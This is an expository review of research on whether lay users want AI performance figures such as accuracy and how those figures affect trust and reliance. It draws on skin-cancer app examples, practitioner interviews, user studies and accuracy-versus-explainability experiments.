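# Accuracy figures and lay users of AI: whether people want them and how they affect trust

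## What does it mean to tell someone how well an AI system performs?

Developers usually summarise the performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in a number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases in which the system's output is correct. Engineers use such performance metrics to compare models, but the figures also reach lay users, people without training in AI who use or are affected by an AI system. Most controlled experiments on how lay users respond to these figures date from 2019 to 2023 and used simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into a few categories. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also covered newer systems, including chatbots.

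Suppose someone photographs a mark on their arm with a phone app. The result reads "harmless", and a line below it says the app is "90% accurate". Such apps are easy to find. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports that a review of European app stores found 420 skin apps, 60% of them aimed at patients, and that a 2026 update identified 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer.

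The app's accuracy figure means that its output matched the right answer nine times out of ten on some collection of images the user has never seen. It does not mean that the mark has a nine-in-ten chance of being harmless, though that is the natural way to read it.

### How developers arrive at the figure

A classifier learns from examples with known answers, in this case photographs of marks that doctors have already diagnosed. Developers set some of these photographs aside before training, because a model can fit its training examples so closely that it does well on them and badly on new ones. After training, they run the model on the held-back photographs and report the percentage of its predictions that match the doctors' diagnoses.

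Outsiders can test a finished product in much the same way. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, selected 102 images with known diagnoses, 51 malignant and 51 benign, to upload to four apps, including ChatGPT. Someone always has to choose the images, and a different set can produce a different accuracy percentage.

The percentage also hides what kind of mistakes the app makes. Take an invented test of 100 images, half of which show cancer:

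| | Output: "suspicious" | Output: "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer (50 images)** | 42 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) |
| **No cancer (50 images)** | 2 (false positives) | 48 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells divided by the total, (42 + 48) / 100 = 90%. Precision is the share of the app's alarms that are right, 42 / (42 + 2), or about 95%. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the app catches, 42 / (42 + 8) = 84%. *Classification*, a lesson from Google's machine learning course, points out that which of these matters most depends on the task and on the consequences of each kind of error. TACC's teaching notes, *Measuring and Validating Classification Model Quality*, use the example of tumours, where most people would probably think a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

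Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off above which the app's classifier score counts as suspicious. Lowering the cut-off might turn six of the missed cancers into correct alarms and six of the cleared marks into false alarms. The app would then miss two cancers instead of eight. Recall would rise to 96% and precision would fall to about 86%, but accuracy would still be 90%, so the line on the screen would not change.

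A person whose result was "harmless" needs to know what share of "harmless" results are right, which none of the three metrics measures. In the table, that share is 48 out of 56, or 86%. With the lower cut-off, it is 42 out of 44, or 95%. These values hold only where cancer is as common as in the test, and it is far rarer among marks that people photograph at home.

Real products can do badly on both kinds of error at once. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 1,204 pigmented marks with SkinVision, a commercial app. The app labelled 27 times more marks "high risk" than dermatologists did, and its recall was between 41% and 83%.

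### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence

A stated accuracy, such as the "90%" under the result, is the figure a developer or researcher gives users, usually measured on held-back test data. How well it predicts accuracy in use depends on how closely the test data match what users submit. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which sold consumers a detector of AI-written text advertised as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that accuracy was lower because the model had been tuned only for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy.

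An accuracy figure can mislead people even when it isn't falsely advertised. *From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 article on melanoma screening, reports that skin apps advertised as having 95% recall often struggle to reach 80% when lay people use them. Most recent validation studies used banks of well-lit, centred photographs taken with specialist lenses, unlike the photographs people take at home with their phones.

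Observed accuracy, also called experienced accuracy, is how often the system is right in the cases a particular user encounters. It can differ from the stated figure by chance. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, about 35% of people who try it on ten cases will encounter no errors, and about 26% will encounter two or more. Users may not notice these errors, because recognising one requires knowing the right answer. Someone who asks a system about a skin mark may not learn the answer for months, if ever. *How Accurate Does It Feel* (2023) cites earlier work in which non-experts often accepted wrong labels as valid, so the system seemed more accurate to them than it was.

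A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct. It may be high for one photograph and low for the next, while the stated accuracy stays the same. The estimate can be wrong. Outputs with a score of 90% are correct nine times in ten only if the developers have made the scores match how often such outputs are actually correct.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used all three numbers with 418 lay users in the UK. (XAI stands for explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people.) In the introduction, participants learned in plain terms how accurate a skin-cancer classifier was overall. Each participant then judged its output on one of five sets of 15 cases. The sets contained different mixtures of right and wrong predictions, so observed accuracy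 varied between participants. Every case also came with a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a rough indicator of confidence, and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data. The two scores could differ widely; for example, one image had a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. By design, each set included at least one confident but wrong prediction.

### Trust and reliance

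If the person with the skin mark believes the 90%, they may think better of the app. They may also cancel an appointment with a doctor. Researchers call the opinion trust and the action reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automated systems from which AI researchers still take much of their vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, and researchers measure it by how often the person follows that output.

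Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. In one of Lee and See's examples, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People may also accept advice from an AI system despite reservations about it, according to earlier findings cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

A user may agree with a system without having relied on it, so agreement alone doesn't measure reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the system's answer and could revise theirs. This order lets researchers compute a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the system's answer. Suppose a participant judges 20 marks, disagrees with the app on eight and switches to its answer on six of those. The switch fraction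 is 75%. The participant's final answers match the app's in 18 of the 20 cases, which looks like heavier reliance, but the participant had reached 12 of those answers alone. Definitions vary, and Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that users change after seeing the advice. By that definition, the same participant scores 30%.

A high switch fraction is good only if users should have followed the system. Over-reliance means following a system when one should not, and under-reliance means ignoring it when one should follow it. Lee and See give examples of both from earlier automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so risked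 losing their benefits. Researchers therefore do not aim for the highest possible trust. A user who trusted the app in the table completely would accept all eight cancers it missed as harmless, while one who dismissed it completely would gain nothing from the 42 it caught.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the system only when it is more likely to be right than they are. The corresponding attitude is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how well the system performs. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

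Experiments tend to judge reliance in hindsight, counting every wrong output that a participant followed as over-reliance, but users must decide without knowing whether an output is right. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, and who cannot tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones, does best by following a 90% accurate system every time. The experiments' scoring would still count a tenth of those decisions as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis take the stricter view that such a user is merely complying, and that appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect. The disagreement affects what one can expect of an accuracy figure, because a single percentage can help users decide whether a system is generally better than they are, but not which of its outputs to doubt.

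Lay users may also not draw these distinctions very finely. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate, for each case, their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were closely correlated, at 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A trust questionnaire may therefore measure little more than people's impression of how often the system is right. The experiment collected only ratings, so it cannot show whether participants would have acted on them.

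Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibrated trust as a general goal. The idea came from research on operators of industrial automation, and it assumes there is a known correct answer to judge the system against. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, and the hiker follows it, finds no shelter there, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was well placed, but this is not enough to tell whether the decision was good. The objection has less force when an AI system judges whether a skin mark is cancer, which has a correct answer, than when it gives open-ended advice, where "accurate" may have no clear meaning.

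### Performance among the other things users may ask

People might want to know more about a system than how often it is wrong. Researchers call each kind of question they might have an explanation need. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew on the technical literature and earlier lists to compile a bank of questions users might ask, grouped by type. For the skin app, a question about data might be whose skin the training photographs showed. Questions about output might be what "harmless" covers and what to do with the result. Questions about performance might be how often the app errs and in which direction. A user might also ask how the app sorts marks overall, why it cleared this one, why it did not flag it, and what would have to change in the picture for the result to be "suspicious".

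A small screen has room to answer only some of these questions, and users have limited attention. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom for users without an AI background, but those users may disagree. We therefore need to find out whether lay users want to know how well an AI system performs, and how telling them affects their trust in the system and their reliance on it.

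## Where does the claim that lay users rank performance last come from?

The claim goes back to a short passage in *Questioning the AI*, where Liao and colleagues report interviews with 20 user-experience (UX) and design practitioners at IBM. By 2020 researchers had published many algorithms for explaining AI outputs, and Liao and colleagues wanted to know where these fell short of what people building real products needed. They did not set out to measure how much users care about accuracy, and they write that the low rank of performance surprised them.

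### Building the question bank

Liao and colleagues expected practitioners to lack a shared technical understanding of explanations, so they built the interviews around their XAI Question Bank. To compile it, they first grouped existing explanation algorithms by the form of explanation each one produces, such as a list of the features that weighed most in a prediction, and then matched each form to the questions it could answer. For the skin app, such a list might answer "Why did it call this mark suspicious?" but not "What would have made it say harmless?"

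Liao and colleagues took four types of question (how, why, why not and what if) from earlier research that had collected users' questions about devices that adapt to their surroundings. They added two more, about what would have to change to get a different result and what could change without altering it. With training data, output and performance, that made nine categories, each with a leading question and a few examples.

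### Six cards and an optional sort

All the interviewees had worked on the design of an AI product and knew its users well. Together they covered 16 products, with uses that included business decisions, medicine, human resources and the training of AI models. In a video call of 45 to 60 minutes, each interviewee picked a product, described it and listed as many questions as they could think of that its users might ask. They then went through on-screen cards, one for each type of question, and said whether users had asked questions of that type or, if not, when they might.

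After pilot interviews, Liao and colleagues merged the nine categories into six cards to save time. If any time remained, interviewees sorted the cards by their "priority to address" and gave reasons for the order. The paper reports a rough position for only three of the six:

| Card | Categories on the card | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Why this result | Why; why not | Often at the top |
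| What would change the result | What if; how to get a different result; how to keep this one | Not high |
| How the system works | How | None given |
| Training data | Input | None given |
| Output | Output | None given |
| Performance | Performance | Repeatedly at the bottom |

According to the interviewees, performance came last especially for users without an AI background and for less critical decisions, so its rank depended partly on what was at stake.

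The designers also sorted the cards by priority for their product team, which is not quite the same as how much users want each answer. About two thirds of the products already offered some description of their data or algorithm, while only 37.5% explained individual decisions. Some designers may have put "why this result" first because their product had no answer to it yet.

### Why practitioners held back the numbers

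Many interviewees hesitated to show users metrics such as accuracy, and some thought lay users would find a number hard to interpret. This is plausible, since people can easily misread "90% accurate". But the people who write the explanations may be part of the problem. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), an experiment on explanations written by developers, the researchers judged 88% of the explanations likely to be incomprehensible to end users without machine-learning expertise. Developers often used terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix" when plain words would have worked. Users who can't understand a figure presented this way may still want to know how often the system is wrong.

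Interviewees also feared that a system would do better or worse on real data than on test data, and that the mismatch might deter users. Liao and colleagues cite one of the experiments on stated and observed accuracy here. This is mainly a concern for product teams, who elsewhere in the paper often worry that users trust their product too little and hope that explanations will improve adoption. Such a team has an incentive to leave out a figure that users' experience may contradict, whether or not users would like to see it. For users, a gap between test results and everyday results is a reason to want more information about performance.

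One interviewee, who worked on business decision support, argued that small improvements in a metric change nothing because, however good the figure is, it is "still not a hundred" and users will have to verify the output anyway. This makes sense for a supply-chain manager who can check a forecast with a phone call and would still make that call if the system's accuracy rose from 90% to 93%. A person at home with a skin mark has no such check, and for them the same rise means three fewer wrong results in every hundred. The argument also doesn't apply to large differences. Even a manager who checks everything would want to know whether the system is right 60% or 95% of the time, because at 60% it may not be worth using.

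Interviewees also repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because the scores do not tell users what to do. One practitioner, who worked on a tool for customising language-processing models, said users struggled to tell whether a score meant they could trust the system. Another pointed out that people rarely put a number on their own confidence in conversation, and called the combination of high precision and 67% confidence "stupid and hard to use". These complaints are about scores for single outputs, so they are not a reason to withhold a system's overall accuracy.

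### What they wanted to tell users instead

The interviewees did want users to understand a system's limits. They thought performance information should help a user decide whether the system is good enough for a particular purpose. A practitioner working on medical imaging wanted to be able to tell users, "we know this fails in this way."

The interviewees also cared about the kind of mistake a tool makes. Developers choose how to trade precision against recall, as with the skin app's cut-off, and several interviewees thought users should be told about that choice because it might change what they do. One explained that doctors tolerate many false alarms because missing a tumour can be life-changing for the patient. A doctor who knows that a tool is set to catch nearly every tumour will expect false alarms. If it is set to avoid false alarms instead, the doctor should look again at the scans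 it clears.

All of these are questions about performance. In slides on the study, Liao and colleagues place the performance category under the aim of judging what an AI system can do, which interviewees had named as one of the main reasons users want explanations. The interviewees seem to have objected more to metrics as an answer than to the question itself. Some concerns about errors may also have come up under other cards. Users tended to ask "why" after a surprising result, when they would be likely to suspect a mistake. Some questions about training data, such as whether it left out important groups, were a way to find out where the system might fail.

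*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a later project that asked users directly. A team designing a system to predict which patients are at risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about it. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. The performance questions were about the system's limits, such as which patients it might work worse for, and none mentioned a standard metric.

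Performance came fourth in that count, behind "why", much as the IBM practitioners would have predicted, but the team still made it one of its four design priorities. The participants were nine medical professionals, four of them recruited through the company, so they don't represent the public, though their questions do match what the practitioners had wanted to explain. Those questions were harder to answer because the engineers doubted that general descriptions of the system's limits would be reliable or useful. The team decided instead to show an uncertainty level beside each prediction, which is close to the confidence score that the earlier interviewees had dismissed.

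### Can practitioners speak for users?

The study's main weakness is that it explored users' questions through design practitioners. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim a complete analysis of what users need. They also note that all the interviewees worked for one organisation and that the products mostly supported high-stakes tasks, where the need for explanation may have been greater. The finding that performance matters less when less is at stake was therefore probably based on few low-stakes products.

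The card sort is weak evidence. It was optional, and the paper does not report how many people did it or where each person put the performance card. Interviews with the three design team leads focused on the general state of explanation in AI products, so perhaps no more than 17 people sorted any cards. "Repeatedly" could mean five of them or fifteen. A ranking also doesn't show how much more someone wanted one answer than another, because a person who badly wanted answers to all six questions would still have to put one card last.

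The users in the practitioners' examples include doctors, supply-chain managers and people customising AI models. Many had no AI training, so they count as lay users here, but they were experts in their own fields who used the systems at work and could often judge an output for themselves. Patients, or people choosing an app on their own, may depend much more on being told how often the system is wrong.

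Some practitioners elsewhere considered accuracy important. In *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023) gave 27 UX practitioners from companies of different sizes a simple tool for training image classifiers. The participants used it to design a food-diary app and prepared a presentation for colleagues. When asked what mattered most to communicate, they mentioned accuracy more than anything else, and one thought that without it "the rest is meaningless".

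Yet none of the 27 presentations reported the model's accuracy directly. Most participants who tried to show it adapted the tool's bar chart, which gives the model's scores for a single image. The tool could also produce accuracy tables, but several participants who opened the menu for them did not understand the tables and avoided them. Only seven of the 27 participants had designed with AI before, and the presentations were for colleagues, not users, so the study does not contradict the IBM ranking. It does suggest that designers might also leave accuracy off a screen because they find the metrics confusing themselves.

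Official design advice can also differ from what the IBM interviewees preferred. Microsoft's *Report system performance information* recommends giving users grounded information about how well a system works when they need it to decide whether to adopt the system or how much to rely on it. It also recommends that designers work with an AI practitioner to identify which performance information is relevant to the user, and lists accuracy and false positive and false negative rates among the possible indicators.

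*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence on how well experts predict users' priorities in general. In the study, 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers, recruited for their experience of investing, rated the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5. Both groups thought it important that an explanation should convey how certain the AI is. The specialists rated this 4.15 on average, their third-highest rating, and the workers rated it 4.26, their second-highest. The groups differed more on compactness, meaning that an explanation gives only necessary information. Specialists rated it 3.45, while workers rated it 2.98, the workers' lowest rating of the 12.

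The workers' answers seem to conflict with the IBM practitioners' dismissal of confidence scores, and with the idea that users mainly need protecting from too much information. But people may value certainty in the abstract and still not know what to do with "67%". The workers were also imagining an investment tool, seemed more at ease with technology than the general population, and were rating qualities of explanations, which did not include overall accuracy. Their ratings are only a reason to doubt that experts always know what users want.

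The card sort supports a fairly narrow hypothesis about what design practitioners at IBM believed around 2020. They expected users without AI training to care more about why they got a particular result than about a general performance figure, particularly when little was at stake. Users may well agree, but the interviews cannot show whether they do, or how strongly they would want performance information in a form they could use. The study also cannot show whether a performance figure would change users' trust or reliance, because nobody showed them one and recorded their response.

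Liao and colleagues suggested that product teams run the card sort with users. Other researchers have since used the question bank in studies with users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found needs that the bank had missed, and *Information That Matters* (2024) extended it with questions from AI novices.

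## What do lay users say when they are asked directly?

Some researchers offered lay users a set of explanations to choose from, some asked them to rank or rate kinds of information, and others recorded the questions users came up with on their own. Users sometimes put performance last and sometimes first, depending mainly on what they were trying to do.

### Choosing explanations for a purpose

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews held in the Vancouver area in 2019. For *EUCA* (End-User-Centered explainable AI), Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) recruited 32 adults with no technical knowledge of AI through posters in libraries, in community centres and on online boards. They were aged 19 to 73 and worked in fields such as construction, sales and law. Only six used AI at work or in daily life.

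The researchers used storyboards to present four situations. In three, participants imagined using AI to estimate the price of their house, to predict their risk of diabetes, or to identify birds while preparing for a biology exam. In the fourth, they imagined deciding whether to buy a self-driving car. Each situation included several reasons for wanting an explanation, such as working out whether to trust the AI or how to lower the risk of diabetes.

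For each purpose, participants first said in their own words what they would want to know. Later they went through cards that each showed a different kind of explanation, and picked and ranked the ones they found most useful. One card gave the system's performance. Others showed, for example, which features had most affected the result, similar cases, or the data the system had learned from.

Most participants said that to trust an AI, they would need to know how well it had done on past cases. The next most common request was for the features behind a decision. One participant, thinking about diabetes, wanted the accuracy figure because, they said, a layperson could not judge the AI's medical reasoning even if the AI explained it: "I just know the accuracy and that'll be fine." The IBM practitioners, however, had expected people without AI training to care least about performance.

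A reported figure was not enough for some participants. Some wanted to try the system to see how often it was right. One would rather test-drive the car than watch a video of it. Others looked to the company's reputation or government approval.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, counted the card choices from the same interviews. Participants made 248 sets of choices, each for one purpose in one situation. The performance card appeared in 92 of them, or 37%, which put it sixth of 13 cards. The card showing the most important features came first, with 143. But the position of the performance card varied greatly with the purpose:

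| Purpose | Sets with the performance card | Place among the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to trust the AI | 20 of 38 | Joint 1st |
| Checking for bias | 12 of 20 | Joint 1st |
| Weighing conflicting aims | 7 of 11 | Joint 2nd |
| Checking safety | 6 of 10 | Joint 3rd |
| Discussing a decision with others | 17 of 38 | Joint 3rd |
| Making sense of an unexpected result | 20 of 46 | 4th |
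| Making sense of an expected result | 6 of 21 | Joint 10th |
| Improving the result | 4 of 22 | Joint 10th |
| Telling similar cases apart | 0 of 14 | Last |
| Learning from the AI | 0 of 14 | Last |
| Writing a report | 0 of 14 | Last |

The published counts are broken down by purpose rather than by situation, but some purposes came up in only one situation. Safety, for example, came up only with the self-driving car. The three purposes for which nobody chose the performance card all belonged to the bird exam, where participants had to learn what distinguishes one species from another, and an accuracy figure doesn't help with that. Without those 42 sets, performance would have ranked third overall instead of sixth, so its rank depends heavily on which purposes the researchers included.

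Participants cared whether the bird tool was reliable. One said that using it to learn "depends on how reliable it (AI) really is". Another, discussing diabetes, said that once trust was established, the next question was how the software could help. People may want to know how well a tool performs before they turn to other information.

The card that tied with the performance card for trust showed the AI's output with a certainty figure. The IBM practitioners had dismissed confidence scores, and some participants did find the certainty figure hard to understand.

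These counts measure how often people chose a card, not how high they ranked it, and participants could choose as many cards as they liked. The 248 sets came from only 32 people. All four situations were imaginary, and the researchers picked them because a wrong decision would have serious consequences, so the counts are weak evidence about minor uses of AI.

### When people want the figure, and in what form

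Almost all participants understood accuracy for AI that sorts things into categories, such as the bird tool. The house and diabetes tools predicted a number, so their performance was given as a margin of error, or how far the predictions tend to be from the true values. Many participants struggled with this. One objected that "not everyone is familiar with statistics". The interviewers had already given a five-minute tutorial on the cards and answered questions about them, so people who saw a margin of error in an ordinary app would probably find it even harder to understand.

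A few participants pointed out that a performance figure describes the system as a whole and does not explain any particular result. One participant, imagining that the self-driving car had slowed down unexpectedly, found the figure too general because it did not explain why the car had slowed down. They saw no need to show the figure every time. As another participant put it, "you should know before you use AI".

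A designer may be right not to show an accuracy figure beside each result if the figure never changes. The same figure could still be important on the page where someone decides whether to install the app.

Many participants also wanted more than one overall figure. They often asked how the car had done in a range of tests to judge its safety, and were most concerned about extreme cases, such as a pedestrian running into the road. One participant liked seeing performance broken down by road and weather conditions because it showed how confident to be on rainy days. With the diabetes tool, people wanted to know whether the data included people like them. One woman, who had learned in a class that many studies leave women out, wanted a note if the research behind her result had mostly involved another group.

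These requests resemble the IBM practitioners' wish to explain where a system fails. An overall accuracy figure would not have provided that information. The skin app's "90%" could be correct for the test images as a whole even if the app did much worse on dark skin.

### A ranking that put "AI information" last

A more recent experiment appears to support the practitioners. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, recruited 288 people online, most with little or no experience of approving loans. After eight practice cases, each person accepted or rejected eight loan applications and earned a small bonus for every correct decision. One group worked without AI, while the others had help from an AI system, in most cases with some form of explanation.

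The 192 people who saw explanations ranked three kinds of information by how important each had been to their final decision. They put the applicant's details, such as income, first, the explanation second and "AI information" last. The order was the same for people with higher and lower need for cognition, the psychological term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

"AI information" consisted of the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its 83% accuracy on test data. Participants ranked these three together against the applicant's details and the explanation, so nobody ranked the accuracy figure on its own. Someone who preferred to judge the applications personally would have put the whole category last because of the recommendation, whatever they thought of the accuracy figure.

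Participants also ranked the three items within the category. Those with a lower need for cognition ranked the recommendation above accuracy, while those with a higher need showed no clear order. Accuracy and confidence did not differ clearly in either group. This ranking is better evidence about accuracy than the main one, and it suggests that the accuracy figure was not the most important item to participants, nor clearly the least.

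Accuracy might have mattered little here because the figure was always 83%, while the recommendation and the confidence score changed from one application to the next. A constant figure could not help anyone tell a good applicant from a bad one. It could have affected how seriously people took the AI throughout the session, but they might not have thought of this when asked what had mattered to a particular decision. They had also seen the AI get three of the eight practice cases wrong, which gave them a reason to discount the figure.

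Even the last-place ranking of "AI information" is uncertain. When Cau and Spano split the rankings by the AI's confidence, the category came second for high-confidence recommendations, ahead of explanations, and did not differ significantly from explanations for low-confidence ones. Because each participant judged four applications of each kind, these results are hard to reconcile with an overall ranking that puts the category behind explanations.

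Participants' behavior also suggests that they did not disregard the AI. People can rank a kind of information last and still be guided by part of it, and the odds that a participant would agree with the AI's recommendation were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low.

### What people ask on their own

Rankings cover only the items researchers thought to include. In the interviews for *Information That Matters*, 24 people with little or no experience of AI could ask whatever they liked. They included job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered a program that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, and the other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors the health of older people. They had to vote on whether the system should go into use. They questioned an interviewer for 15 minutes without help,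 then for another 15 with a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank.

Together they asked 388 questions. Of these, 51 (13%) were about performance: 21 about errors, 23 about the system's limitations and 7 about its reliability. Another 31 were about which features the system considered, 18 about why anyone wanted to introduce it and 8 about its cost. Combining three of the researchers' categories slightly inflates performance relative to the other topics, but with 51 questions it was probably not the topic people cared about least.

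The question bank accounts for part of that number. Nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they had seen the list, but questions about errors and limitations came up in the first 15 minutes. One care worker wanted to know how quickly someone could correct the wristband if it reported a fall that had not happened, which a percentage would not answer.

People who ask the same question can also want different information. The researchers give the example "How often does the system make mistakes?" One person asking this might want an error rate, while another might want to know whether the people introducing the system had taken its mistakes seriously.

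Participants who saw a high risk tended to ask about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw a low risk asked more about how it worked in practice. Views of the job program's risks varied widely, and most of the questions about intention concerned that program. Participants mostly saw the wristband as low in risk and high in benefit, and 30 of the 31 questions about practical use were about it, such as whether one could shower with it.

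Questions about errors, limitations and reliability were equally common for both systems. This is weak evidence against the practitioners' view that performance matters less when users see less at stake. Only 12 people considered each system, and the products differed in much more than risk. Neither is a trivial use of AI, since both belong to areas that European Union law treats as potentially high-risk.

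People who were already using a tool asked about different things. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, 12 art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an AI image-search tool for a task from their own research. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. The researchers compared these comments with the 49 questions in the XAI Question Bank and found 11 needs that it did not cover, including what a button does, which museum an image comes from and who made the tool.

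None of the 11 new questions is about a performance metric. But the bank already had questions about performance, and the list of additions doesn't show how often the art historians asked those. Image search also rarely has one right answer, so an accuracy figure would have meant less to them than to someone checking a skin mark. They often asked who made the tool, and they may partly have been asking about performance, since the researchers connect that question with how reliable and responsible users think the makers are. Some of the Vancouver participants also took a company's reputation as a sign of how good its AI was.

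*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) studied 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. According to the summary in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, all kinds of users wanted practical information, while mostly people with technical jobs were interested in the details of the AI. An accuracy figure could be either kind of information. It is a technical detail if it appears as a test score, but it is practical if it shows a birdwatcher that the app often confuses two species.

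People may care about accuracy without asking for a number. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026), a study of AI that sorts healthcare reviews into positive, negative and neutral, 18 participants (30%) wrote that they would reject a system they saw as inaccurate. Others asked for clear reasons for a review's classification, or for a way to trace a result back to the original text.

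### Rating the importance of information

In the 2022 survey by Liao and colleagues, specialists and online workers rated 12 qualities of an explanation separately for each use. The online workers rated conveying the AI's certainty at 4.38 out of 5, joint first, when the aim was to make a decision with the AI's help. Their lowest rating for certainty was 4.12, when the aim was to audit the system, for example for fairness.

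The specialists' ratings for certainty varied slightly more, from 3.83 when the aim was to learn about the subject to 4.31 when it was to adjust their use of the AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they adapted their priorities to the aim. Both gave certainty higher priority for decisions than for learning. Similarly, the Vancouver participants chose the performance card for trust but ignored it for the bird exam.

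*Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that covered AI recommender systems. Respondents gave a median rating of 5 to explaining the criteria behind a result and 4 to giving a percentage that shows how far the result applies to the user. They wanted reasons somewhat more than a number, but most considered the number fairly important too. The percentage was about the individual result, so it is closer to a confidence score than to overall accuracy.

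People tend to rate everything as important, because they can give one item a high score without giving another a low one. A rating of 4 does not show that someone would look at the information, or would miss it if it were absent.

### Does "last" hold, and for whom?

Each method is likely to mismeasure interest in performance in a different way. Spontaneous questions probably understate it, since people cannot ask about something that has not occurred to them. Several participants in *Information That Matters* felt that their picture of the system was incomplete but could not say what was missing. A prepared list probably overstates it, since people may read out a question just because it is on the list. Rankings made after a decision are accurate only if people know what influenced them, and the loan experiment gives reason to doubt that they do.

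Despite these differences, the findings are fairly consistent if we distinguish deciding whether to use a system from using its results. When lay people were deciding whether to trust an AI system, or whether it treated groups fairly, they chose performance as often as any other information. They were much less interested in performance when they had a result and wanted to learn from it or improve it, and performance ranked last for some of those purposes.

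Accuracy figures may come last among the things many lay users want to see with each result. They rank higher among the things users want to know before they start using a system, especially if they can't check its answers. The skin app would therefore give its accuracy figure, and how it differs between skin types, before the first photograph, and the reasons for "suspicious" or "harmless" with each result.

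The evidence for this is still limited. The clearest results come from interviews with 32 people in 2019, before chatbots were widely used. The Vancouver participants could pick the performance card without giving up any other card, so their choices show that they would like the information, but not what they would give up for a more accurate system.

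## Do people care about accuracy when they must choose, and does it depend on the stakes?

Some researchers have made people choose between a more accurate AI system and one that is easier to understand. In several studies, people tended to prefer the more accurate system, and in one they overwhelmingly preferred it for medical decisions. These results conflict with the IBM designers' belief that lay users care least about performance, because such users should mostly have given up some accuracy to get an explanation.

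People may have to choose between a more accurate AI model and one that is easier to explain. A simple model that uses a few facts, such as age and weight, is easy to explain. A deep-learning model, which learns complex patterns from large amounts of data, may combine hundreds of variables in ways that even its engineers cannot follow. The complex model is often more accurate, though on some tasks a simple one does just as well.

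### Trading accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of studies, seven in the US and UK with 2,475 people in total. Samples representative of the two countries first rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant "moderately important". They were told that "explainable" meant that the system's decisions could be put in non-technical terms. The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. Another 261 people rated how important explainability was for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. Their ratings were slightly lower when accuracy was higher, but the average never fell below 3.72.

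Two of the studies then made people trade accuracy against explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". They did this for five uses of AI, including allocating flu vaccines, hiring staff and choosing which standby passengers get a seat on a flight.

On average, participants favoured accuracy over explainability. The mean score was −0.36 among 112 people in the first study and −0.32 among 1,344 in the second, where 0 was the midpoint and negative scores favoured accuracy. Chance is very unlikely to explain either result, but both means were only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied) from the midpoint. Many answers must therefore have favoured explainability.

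The slider probably favoured accuracy, because an accurate AI is useful even if nobody can explain it, but one that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well people understand it. Nussberger and colleagues also note that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made people value accuracy more.

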